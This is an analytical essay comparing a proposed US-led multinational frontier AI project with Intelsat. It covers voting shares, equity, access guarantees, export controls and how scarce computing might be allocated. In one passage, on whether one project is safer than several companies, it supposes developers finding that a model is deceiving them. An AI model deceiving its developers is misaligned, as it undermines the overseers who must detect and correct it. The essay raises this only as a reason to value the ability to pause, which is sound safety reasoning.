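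The founders and others would own the project in these proportions:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which accept the project's limits on training AI, would receive 10 per cent. Half of this would go to them in equal portions and half in proportion to population.
- Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for larger models.

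The sums would be far larger than in Intelsat, where COMSAT's original quota cost $122 million. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If each percentage point of equity cost $10 billion, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders an average of just under $19 billion each. The 23 points for sale would raise $230 billion.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The design has no separate manager like COMSAT and no rule like Intelsat's for choosing between bids.

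Members would agree not to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fiftieth of that, according to the estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). A member could exceed the limit only with the project's approval and under supervision, to check that the new model could not do a significant part of AI research by itself. The project could change the limit over time.

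This is much stricter than Intelsat's protection from rivals, which depended on recommendations that members could ignore. The 2026 design would give the AI project the binding power that the United States wanted for Intelsat but failed to get.

The interim terms would last until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, more cheaply than people can. This is a higher standard than the 2025 report's. If AI matched the best human thinkers in 2030 but couldn't do physical work cheaply enough until 2038, the interim terms would last until 2043, instead of 2035 under the 2025 report's definition. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years.

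The higher standard would therefore keep the American majority in place during the years when the most important decisions might arise. Under the draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI has reached AGI. The draft does not specify who would call the second negotiation or what would happen if it failed, whereas the 1964 treaty at least required the United States to call a conference.

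### How companies could give the United States two-thirds of the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and those that provided more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include:

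- which company develops the AI;
- limits on the values and instructions that developers build into it;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, or to declare that an outsider is not in good standing;
- enforcement of the rules and amendments to the treaty.

The list leaves out the budget, the price of using the AI and the approval of other members' training runs. Unless the members added these to the list, the United States could apparently decide all three alone. In 1964 it needed other members' votes to approve Intelsat's budget or set the charge for using the satellites.

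If governments bought all 23 points for sale, and the countries in good standing could vote with their 10, a major decision would need 66.7 votes. The United States would have 52 and need 14.7 more. The other founders would together have 15, so any one of them with more than a third of a point could block the decision unless the United States found votes elsewhere.

The split of votes changes if companies buy the equity, because they would share in the profits but have no votes. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 points would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent, enough to make major decisions alone. All the other governments together would hold 32.5 per cent, just short of the third needed to block a major decision.

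It is unclear whether the 10 points for countries in good standing would carry votes. The main text ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that nonmembers would not vote. The table shows the American share of votes under each reading, assuming that governments buy any shares that companies do not.

| Points bought by companies | Countries in good standing vote | They do not vote |
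|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| 12 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 77.6% |

On the second reading, companies would need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes. This could easily happen, since the author wants companies to invest partly for the large amount of capital they can provide.

The United States might even start with two-thirds of the vote. Governments would hold only 77 points until someone bought some of the other 23, so the United States would again have 67.5 per cent unless someone voted on behalf of the unsold equity. It could then choose the developer or amend the treaty until other governments had bought more than one point and brought its share below two-thirds.

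As a safeguard against this, the main text would also require two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. The United States would need the support of five other founders however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this rule. It also omits switches that would let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres, and encryption that would divide each model's weights among the founders so that six of them had to agree to unlock them.

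These omissions may be slips in a rough draft, but they would remove most of the allies' protection. Restoring the founders' rule would solve much of the problem. The drafters could also require two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States would then need 14.7 percentage points from other governments, no matter how much companies bought.

### Comparison with Intelsat's rules

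| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | AI design, main text | AI design, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Based on use, at most 40% | 52% or more | 52% or more |
| Can it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it needs from others for a major decision | 12.5 votes, or 8.5 on some matters after sixty days | At least three governors, and enough votes to reach two-thirds | Five founders, and any votes it lacks for two-thirds | Any votes it lacks for two-thirds, possibly none |
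| Can it block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The draft treaty could give the United States more power than it had in 1964. The voting threshold then was the American vote plus a fixed number of other votes. The draft treaty instead sets the threshold as a fraction of the votes, so it falls as companies buy equity.

The proposal's main text is stricter than the 1964 rules in one respect, because it would count small and large founders equally. Intelsat's 1973 rules also counted members equally, but they let other members overrule the United States. In the AI design, the other founders could withhold their consent but not overrule the United States, because governments other than the United States would have at most 48 per cent of the votes.

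The design also drops the link between ownership and use that Intelsat adopted in 1973. The United States would keep its 52 per cent even if other countries came to use most of the AI. It would then gain from high prices, which it could apparently set alone.

### What members, investors and outsiders would receive

The draft treaty divides the benefits as follows.

| Group | Profits | Votes | Access |
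|---|---|---|---|
| Member states, including founders | In proportion to investment | Yes | Paid access to chosen models, and the right to buy advanced chips |
| Companies and individuals that invest | In proportion to investment | No | None specified |
| Other countries in good standing | Part of the 10% set aside | Unclear, probably not | Paid access to chosen models |
| Countries not in good standing | None | No | None, and no AI-related trade |

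To remain in good standing, an outsider would have to stay below the training limit unless it had permission to exceed it, show that it had complied, and avoid cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Its share of the profits might be worth having. If 190 countries were in good standing, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive about 0.076 per cent of the project, or $76 million a year on annual profits of $100 billion.

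Outsiders would also receive promises that members would not use AI to violate outsiders' sovereignty. They would get a "fair share" of resources that AI made newly valuable, though the draft does not define that term.

Outsiders would use the AI through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. They would not get a copy of the model, and they could use only the models the project chose to offer. The main text includes a promise that this access would be cheap, but the draft treaty has no terms on its price.

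Intelsat's promise was broader because, under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, non-members paid the same rate as members. In the AI design, access would depend on good standing, which the members would decide by a two-thirds vote. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes and the founders' rule did not apply, it could cut off a country on its own. The draft has no arbitration procedure for the country to challenge the decision.

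The reason for the difference is that a telephone channel is about equally safe in anyone's hands, while a powerful model could, according to the proposal, help someone make a biological weapon. A project that had to offer every model to every applicant could not withhold the most dangerous ones. This justifies restricting some models, but it does not explain why customers should pay different prices for the same model.

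Members would not necessarily get better models than outsiders. The draft gives them profits, votes and chips on top of what outsiders receive, but no right to use the project's best AI. The 2025 report suggested full technological access for a small group of founders. An ally that paid $19 billion for its equity would probably want a written guarantee of such access.

### Other designs led by the United States

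Belfield names Intelsat as one precedent for a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, but prefers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. That programme placed participating countries in three tiers, based partly on how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got the aircraft.

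Belfield considered requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution. All three could lead to deadlock or let other countries outvote the United States. He therefore expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave but would have no formal vote. On ordinary matters this would differ little from Forethought's design, which also lets the United States pass those decisions alone. On major decisions, Forethought's design would let the other founding members block the United States without leaving the project.

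In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a plan that would use an ordinary company instead of a treaty organization. People, companies and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, probably American ones. Each country might have a limit on its holdings, such as 20 per cent. In his illustration, there are three classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy shares with one vote, but only citizens of countries that accepted certain rules on AI could buy the others.

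Such classes could separate money from power even more sharply than Forethought's design. In a company with a million shares, for example, 900,000 might carry one vote each, 99,000 might carry 10 and 1,000 might carry 1,000. The last group would make up 0.1 per cent of the shares but have about 35 per cent of the votes. A country that bought 20 per cent of the company in one-vote shares would have 7 per cent of the votes. As the company's regulator, the United States could also block a product whatever the shareholders wanted.

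Bostrom argues that private investors would give the project some protection from seizure, because wealthy and influential people in the host country would lose money if their government seized it. A company could also rely on existing property law, while a new organization would need a treaty. But he concedes that other governments might consider an Intelsat-like body more legitimate, and might also prefer it for tax reasons, since the United States would normally tax an American company's profits.

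### Designs without the United States

Other proposals would pool the resources of countries that cannot afford frontier AI alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of such countries, with collective governance and guaranteed access for members. Its precedents are CERN and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries created to compete with American firms.

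Their economic argument would also apply to an organization like Intelsat. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries can share that cost. The cost of running the model rises with use, and each country can pay for its own use. Intelsat's members similarly shared the cost of the satellites but paid for their own earth stations.

A brief by Public AI also takes Airbus as its model and proposes a "Public AI Company", a partnership between governments and private firms. *AI Multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, proposes that a small coalition of countries and public-interest organizations jointly own and govern computing, data and models. The coalition would start with practical projects, such as monitoring biological threats, and have 36 months to deliver them. This plan is much more modest than a race to AGI, and closer to how Intelsat began, with a single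 satellite.

The most expensive of these plans dates from June 2026, just after the United States used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes that the European Union, Canada and Australia spend about $500 billion over four years to build frontier AI themselves. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Leicht warns that these figures could be far off, and expects some readers to take the essay as proof that the idea would never work.

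A company-like organization would develop the AI, and the members' treasuries would provide most of the money and own the equity. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the developers but stay out of the technical work. A government that left early would lose what it had paid in. Intelsat was more lenient and settled accounts with members that left.

Other countries could also contribute money to Leicht's project. In return they would get guaranteed access one level below the members', but not full voting rights.

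## Would the United States and its allies agree to such a project?

Forethought's design works only if the United States wants partners and they accept a minority of the votes. By late 2026 the United States was instead offering other countries AI through sales, export licences and supply-chain agreements, which gave them no share in an American model and no vote on its development. In 1964 it agreed to share satellites that it could have built alone, but several of its reasons for sharing are now weaker.

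### Influence without shared ownership

Forethought stresses that no foreign government forced the United States to share its satellites. The United States committed itself to an international system before consulting any partners or working out how the system would operate. It wanted influence in developing countries and a success against the Soviet Union, and a system that looked purely American would have served both aims badly.

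American officials still want that influence. A Commerce Department official, David Fogel, called the competition with China "a race America has to win", as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The programme he was describing helps American companies sell AI abroad. In November the department chose 33 groups of companies whose exports would get priority review, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's new name for AI.)

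*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme approves deals that industry would pursue anyway. If this is right, one of the main reasons for creating Intelsat does not apply to AI. AT&T had little commercial reason to connect poor countries, so Kennedy's government needed a new organization to reach them. AI companies can sell to most countries over the internet, and the United States gains influence from those sales without giving other countries a vote.

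The United States also controls where the best chips go. A November 2026 agreement will allow Qatar to import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 of them are for data centres that American companies operate. The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting rules.

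Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to an alliance. It had 24 member countries in June 2026, and 35 countries had signed a related statement on AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, called the partnership "a two-way street" in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). By August the department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories to choose between the American coalition and a Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

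Pax Silica's projects are also small. They include a logistics platform in Panama and a course in advanced manufacturing. In December the United States and nine partners signed another declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million, which is 0.025 per cent of the $1 trillion that Forethought estimates for the cost of the largest training run.

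A joint project would still offer the United States some things it can't easily get from licences. In its 2026 design, Forethought lists help with costs, first claim on scarce chips, suppliers' promises not to sell to rivals, and the work of foreign researchers who might not want to join a project that helped one country dominate. The help with costs is less persuasive than it looks, because the other eight founders would pay for only 15 per cent of the project, and companies and individuals would invest without getting votes. An American president could reasonably ask why other governments should get votes for their money when private investors would not.

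### Why allies might settle for a small share

European governments accepted a junior role in Intelsat because they had no rocket that could launch a rival system. Their successors are in a similar position, since the frontier project without the United States that Leicht proposes would be very expensive and might not catch up. The American decision to shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 also showed how quickly foreign customers could lose a model they relied on. A minority vote and a written promise of access would be better than access that can end so suddenly.

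But the plans for jointly owned AI described in the previous section come from researchers and advocates outside government. The most prominent government initiative, Britain's, asks for something much more modest. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

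- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Under this plan, companies would keep their models and no country would gain a vote on what they build, which makes the plan much easier for the United States to accept than an Intelsat for AI. The plan is also open to China, a G20 member. Britain's main contribution is expertise. It has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models and plans to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

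The compact would not give Britain benefits such as profits or guaranteed access to the best models, which a share in a joint project might. But it is probably a better guide than a joint project to what allied governments will ask for in the near future, because it would require little of them and would let the United States keep control.

### Companies that already own the technology

The US government had a lot of leverage over American companies in 1964. The Defense Department and NASA had developed much of the early satellite technology, and none of the companies could launch a satellite without a government rocket. Congress could therefore create COMSAT and give it a leading role before any company had a satellite business to lose.

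Frontier AI is already a large private business. In 2025 Forethought put the AI market at more than $600 billion and the satellite communications market at about $23 billion. Private companies own almost all the specialized chips and employ the people who know how to train the models. Governments would have to hire experts quickly to supervise them.

Under the 2026 design, a company that won the development contract could benefit. The project would pay for much larger training runs than the company could afford. Governments could order chips years in advance, commission power plants and waive environmental rules that delay new data centres. The draft treaty would also let members transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company.

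A company that the project didn't hire would have to stop training frontier models unless the project gave it permission. Suppose this halved the value of two companies worth $1 trillion each. Compensating their shareholders in full would cost $1 trillion, as much as Forethought's estimate for the largest training run. Without compensation, both companies would have strong reasons to fight the treaty in Congress and the courts. The project could reduce this opposition by hiring several companies, but it would then have to decide how they should share their methods.

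The government could use the force of law instead. It showed with Fable 5 that it can take a private model off the market. Making a company's researchers work for an international organization would be much harder, since they could resign.

### Military uses

Forethought accepts that AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, because it could help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The United States would therefore hesitate to share AGI, and American law might forbid it. American arms export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to obtain technical information about military satellites.

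Intelsat's members avoided much of the problem by building separate military systems, which the 1971 treaty allowed them to do without consultation. That solution works badly for AI, because the same model can write commercial software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. If an AI treaty exempted military models from its limit on training, every member could use the exemption to build a frontier model. Without an exemption, the Pentagon would need the project's approval for its most powerful models. The United States might be able to grant that approval with its own majority, but this would do little to reassure other countries.

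Forethought proposes keeping the membership small. The five founders that already share intelligence would find it easiest to agree. But the United States also needs the four founders that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, and each added member makes secrecy harder to maintain.

### Promises from a country that expects to get stronger

The Intelsat agreements took only two years to negotiate after the 1962 Act, partly because the United States was in a hurry. Telephone companies planned to expand transatlantic cables greatly by 1966, and the new cables might have taken Intelsat's potential customers before it could sign them up. The US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites wherever either satellites or cables would do.

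The promise to renegotiate also helped. The United States was trading away influence that both sides expected it to lose anyway.

That trade fails if the United States' lead is growing. Suppose the United States could insist on 60 per cent of the votes today. If it expected that share to fall to 50 per cent in five years, it would give up little by promising to renegotiate. If it expected the share to rise to 75 per cent, it would happily make the same promise, but its allies would be foolish to rely on it. They would want permanent guarantees at the start, which would require the United States to give up a great deal. Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead would make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control, but its 2026 design keeps the interim terms.

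The available measurements mostly compare the United States with China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Their range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips implies between 3 and 12 per cent. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

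This compares two sites, not two countries, but figures for chip production also suggest a large American lead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The gap between the best models is smaller. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at about nine months, up from three to six.

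None of this directly measures the American lead over allies, which is what would matter in a renegotiation with them. But no ally has a frontier AI industry as large as America's, and the cost of the largest training runs keeps rising. The allies' bargaining power comes mainly from chips, and it may be strongest now.

### What the allies could withhold

The United States depended on its allies for ground stations and radio frequencies in 1964, but not for the satellites themselves. For AI it depends on them for the hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces the most advanced chips. Forethought considers both irreplaceable for now. The allies could try several kinds of pressure:

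| Threat | Who could make it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold lithography machines | The Netherlands | ASML would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate |
| Withhold advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American military support, and the design leaves it out of the founding group |
| Supply China instead | Both, and other chip suppliers | Taiwan would be strengthening the country that claims its territory |
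| Close their markets to American AI | Any ally | Their own businesses would lose the best models |
| Bar citizens from American projects | Any ally | Researchers could emigrate |
| Build a rival project | Several allies together | It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take years |

Forethought argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most decisions. This argument has some merit, but asking for little also gives the allies less reason to risk a fight with their main military protector.

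The United States has also secured some of their cooperation without giving them a vote on AI. Japan, Australia and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, and Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). At least five of the eight countries that would join the United States as founders have therefore promised to work with it on supply chains. In the November chip rule, the United States also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with possible import restrictions and tighter licensing.

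If the Netherlands or another ally gives up sales to China, it could reasonably ask for a say in which exports to China the United States approves. Records released by a House committee show that the United States approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, although they don't show that any were delivered (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

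The allies would do best to bargain together, as the Europeans did in 1963. Forethought recommends forming a coalition before approaching the United States. This would probably slow the talks, because a bloc with leverage can hold out for better terms. I expect the coalition would win firmer guarantees on chips and access long before it won a share in an American AI company.

### Would one project be safer than several companies?

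Forethought's 2026 design favours a joint project mainly because a project with no close competitor could slow down without being overtaken. If developers found that a model was deceiving them, for example, a company with rivals three months behind would be under pressure to carry on, while a project with a two-year lead could stop and investigate. According to the design, even a pause of a few months at a critical time could be extremely valuable.

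Getting that lead would probably mean powerful AI arrives sooner. If companies would otherwise spend $100 billion on their largest training run, the project would spend between $300 billion and $1 trillion. The author would accept faster development in return for more control later, but members might never agree to use the lead for a pause. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to approve a "responsible scaling policy", which would tie further development to safety precautions. Much would depend on how strict the policy was, and on whether companies' purchases of equity had already given the United States two-thirds of the votes.

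Whether a multilateral project would make power more or less concentrated depends on the alternative. A project that nine democracies supervise is less likely to serve one country's ruler than one that the US government runs alone. According to a summary of *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought's Will MacAskill presents a multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American one. But frontier AI in 2026 belongs to several competing companies, and replacing them with one project would put much more power in one place.

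The author also argues that a coalition of democracies would resist dictatorship because its members would fear one another, and because the typical democratic leader is unlikely to want a dictatorship. This argument assumes that the typical member makes the decisions. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would make most decisions alone, so only the coalition's rules on major decisions would protect against an authoritarian American president. The argument therefore depends on the founders' rule that the draft treaty omits.

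A more ordinary danger is that the project might make decisions too slowly. COMSAT complained in the 1990s that Intelsat's members took too long to agree, and new satellites then took years to build, while AI companies release new models every few months. The American majority would keep most decisions quick, but each safeguard for the allies would add delay. A regulated private market avoids this problem and probably produces more new ideas, but it leaves companies under the same pressure to compete. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in existing companies falls between an Intelsat-style project and a regulated market. It would change the least about how AI companies work, so it would also do the least to stop them from racing.

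The argument for a joint project is strong if the United States is about to take over AI development itself, but much weaker otherwise. Allied governments could sensibly prepare a design for a joint project in case that happens, and pursue something like the Manchester Compact if it doesn't.

### Nine founders and everyone else

The nine founding countries have roughly 9 per cent of the world's population but would start with 67 per cent of the project's equity. The design's author calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks a larger one would not be feasible.

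A project under the United Nations would have a better claim to represent everyone. But according to Forethought, it would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and any of the five countries with a veto on the Security Council could stop it. American officials kept Intelsat's founding talks out of the UN for similar reasons.

Intelsat's early growth suggests that many excluded countries would join anyway, on terms they had not written. Most countries today could not afford to train a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to, and they would get a share of the profits. But they would have less reason to trust the project than countries had to trust Intelsat, because frontier AI, unlike a telephone system, could do their citizens' jobs or help a foreign government dominate them. A country with no vote would also have to rely on the members' goodwill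 to enforce the draft's promises to outsiders.

### How China might respond

China would give up more than any other country by accepting the limit on training. Under the design, China would be invited to join only after the founding, on the assumption that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

The terms are unattractive to China. If it bought all 23 percentage points of equity for sale under the design, it would have 23 per cent of the votes, or about 26 per cent if countries in good standing could not vote, but it would need more than a third to block a major decision. It would also have no part in the rule that six founders must agree. In return, it would have to stop training its own frontier models unless a project with an American majority gave it permission.

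If China refused, the members would cut it off from all AI-related trade. That threat is weaker now because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in November 2026 it restricted the use of American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chinese companies have responded by relying more on Huawei. China also has an advantage in electricity, which could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Electricity can't fully replace better chips, but it lets China run larger numbers of less efficient ones.

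A more plausible offer would give China something it can't get alone, such as a verified limit on both American and Chinese training. The founders could also give it a say in when to exceed that limit. Forethought recognizes that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but American politicians who describe AI as a race would find such an offer hard to defend. The G20 talks in 2027 are an easier place to start, since neither country would have to hand over its models or accept the other's majority.

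The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for 27 years, but its absence did little harm, partly because most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic. China's absence would harm an AI project far more, because the members could not safely slow down while a competitor nine months behind them kept going.

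## Could access to shared AI computing and models be guaranteed in the same way?

A country that joined a shared AI project would probably care less about its votes than about whether it could use the AI when it needed to. Intelsat's treaty dealt with the same worry through equal prices, rules on capacity and a right to arbitration. But Intelsat shared only satellite capacity, while an AI project could share computing capacity, paid use of a model, or a model's weights. Intelsat's rules suit computing fairly well, paid use less well, and weights hardly at all, although a country with its own copy of the weights has the least need of a guarantee.

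### Computing, paid use and weights

Computing capacity is time on the chips in a data centre, which a member can use to run any software, including its own models. A member that pays to use a model sends requests to it on someone else's machines and gets answers back. A member with the weights has the model itself and can run it on any suitable computers.

| What members share | What equal access would mean | Who could withdraw it | Could the user continue alone? |
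|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The same price for the same kind of chip, and a fair part of the hours when they are scarce | The data centre's operator and the government of the country it is in | Yes, if it can find other computers |
| Paid use of a model | The same version on the same day, at the same price and with the same limits | The developer, the developer's government and the data centre's operator | No |
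| Weights | The same copy at the same time | No one, once the user has a complete copy, though the developer can withhold the next version | Yes, with enough chips, electricity and engineers |

A ministry that rents computing can move its software to another data centre, at some cost and delay, but one that pays for a model by the request has no copy to move. Satellite capacity was more like computing than like a model, since Intelsat relayed whatever its members sent.

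### Which of Intelsat's rules carry over

From 1973, each member's ownership share in Intelsat matched its share of use. A computing pool could copy this by counting chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). For paid use of models, counting what each member spends would be better, because a request to a large model can cost far more than one to a small model. The rule doesn't work for model weights that members run on their own machines, because the project can't easily tell how much each member uses them. Members would have to agree on fixed contributions instead.

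Intelsat's single price is easy to copy, and one frontier model already has something like it. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so the company offers it only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web, they pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. But the common price doesn't help organizations that can't get into the programme.

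A seller could also charge everyone the same price and still treat them differently. Intelsat's pricing rule applied to each "type of utilization", and an AI project could define an older model, slower answers or a lower monthly limit as a separate type. A useful guarantee would have to specify the model version, speed and usage limits as well as the price.

Each Intelsat member used its own country's earth station, which was useless without a satellite. The nearest equivalent for AI is a national data centre, which could be worth much more because a country that has a model's weights can run the model there without anyone else's help. Paying to use a model that someone else runs requires only an account and an internet connection. That makes it cheap for a poor country to start, but leaves it with no alternative if it loses access.

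### A month when requests are double the supply

Suppose 40 governments own a computing pool (all the numbers here are invented). The pool supplies 100 million chip-hours a month, the output of about 137,000 chips running day and night. It charges $2 an hour, which covers its costs of $200 million a month. A mid-sized country owns 2 per cent of the pool and wants 6 million hours this month, or 6 per cent of the supply, to train a model for its health service. Altogether, the members ask for 200 million hours.

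The common price doesn't determine who gets the computing when every member is willing to pay $2 and the pool can meet only half of the requests. Intelsat's treaty similarly set a rule for prices but none for dividing capacity among international users when a satellite was full.

The pool could halve every request, which would give the country 3 million hours. But members would soon learn to exaggerate. If the country asked for 12 million hours and the others didn't change their requests, it would get 5.8 million. If every member doubled its request, the country would get 3 million again.

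Allotting hours by ownership share avoids this problem because a member's allotment doesn't depend on how much it requests. The mid-sized country gets 2 million hours.

In an auction, the price rises until requests match the supply. Suppose the largest member owns 40 per cent of the pool and wants 60 million hours at any price. The other members have fixed budgets totalling $280 million, enough for the 140 million hours they want at $2 an hour. They must spend those budgets on the remaining 40 million hours, so the price settles at $7. The mid-sized country's budget of $12 million then buys 1.7 million hours, less than its share of the pool.

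A guaranteed minimum would give every member its first 500,000 hours. That would use 20 million hours and leave 80 million to divide by share. The table compares the results for three members, in millions of hours.

| | Mid-sized member, owns 2% | Largest member, owns 40% | Small member, owns 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 6 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Halving every request | 3 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Allotment by share | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
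| Auction | 1.7 | 60 | 0.14 |
| Guaranteed minimum, then by share | 2.1 | 32.5 | 0.5 |

Allotment by share is the easiest to plan around. The mid-sized country can count on 2 million hours a month and finish its training in three months. Unlike a telephone call, a training run can often wait that long. If members with 18 per cent of the pool asked for nothing, and the rest divided those hours by share, the country would get another 440,000 hours a month.

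The auction gives computing to the highest bidder, who may have the most valuable use for it or may just be the richest country. The pool could partly offset this by refunding its surplus to the owners in proportion to their shares. The auction brings in $700 million, which is $500 million more than the pool's costs, so a 2 per cent owner would get $10 million back. If that owner used exactly its share of 2 million hours, it would pay $14 million, and the refund would reduce its net price to $2 an hour. Each extra hour would still cost $7. In effect, every owner would get its share at cost and could buy more hours or sell those it didn't need. An outsider would pay the same $7 an hour and get no refund.

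Intelsat's practice of basing ownership shares on use causes a problem when computing is scarce. If the pool also allotted hours by share, a country with a 2 per cent share could never use more than 2 per cent of the hours, so its share could never grow, however much computing it needed. Intelsat had spare capacity in the early 1970s, so a growing member could use more. If the pool auctioned hours instead, the largest member's share would rise from 40 to 60 per cent, and its votes would rise too unless the pool capped them.

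Under the 1971 treaty, members could ask Intelsat for separate satellites, but they had to pay for them unless all the Signatories agreed to share the cost. A computing pool could likewise let the mid-sized country pay for extra machines and own the additional share. In the meantime, the fairest arrangement is probably to guarantee each member a small minimum, divide the rest by share, and let members sell hours they don't need on a market.

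### Shared computers that already exist

Europe already runs a pool of this kind, a supercomputer called LUMI that opened in Finland in 2022. Half of its computing time belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, which awards it to researchers who apply from across Europe. The other half belongs to a group of countries that helped pay for the machine. Each country gets time in proportion to its contribution and divides it among its own users as it likes.

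Finland could physically switch LUMI off, but the other owners have little reason to fear this because most of them share EU law and courts with Finland. A pool that included the United States or China would have no such common legal system.

The United States has used expert review instead. Its National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives American researchers computing from government agencies and companies if reviewers approve their proposals. This works for research projects that have an end date, but it would work badly for a hospital or tax office, which needs to know it will still have the computing next year.

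### Frontier models withheld in 2026

Access to the best models was much less secure. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

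The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the order as probably the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

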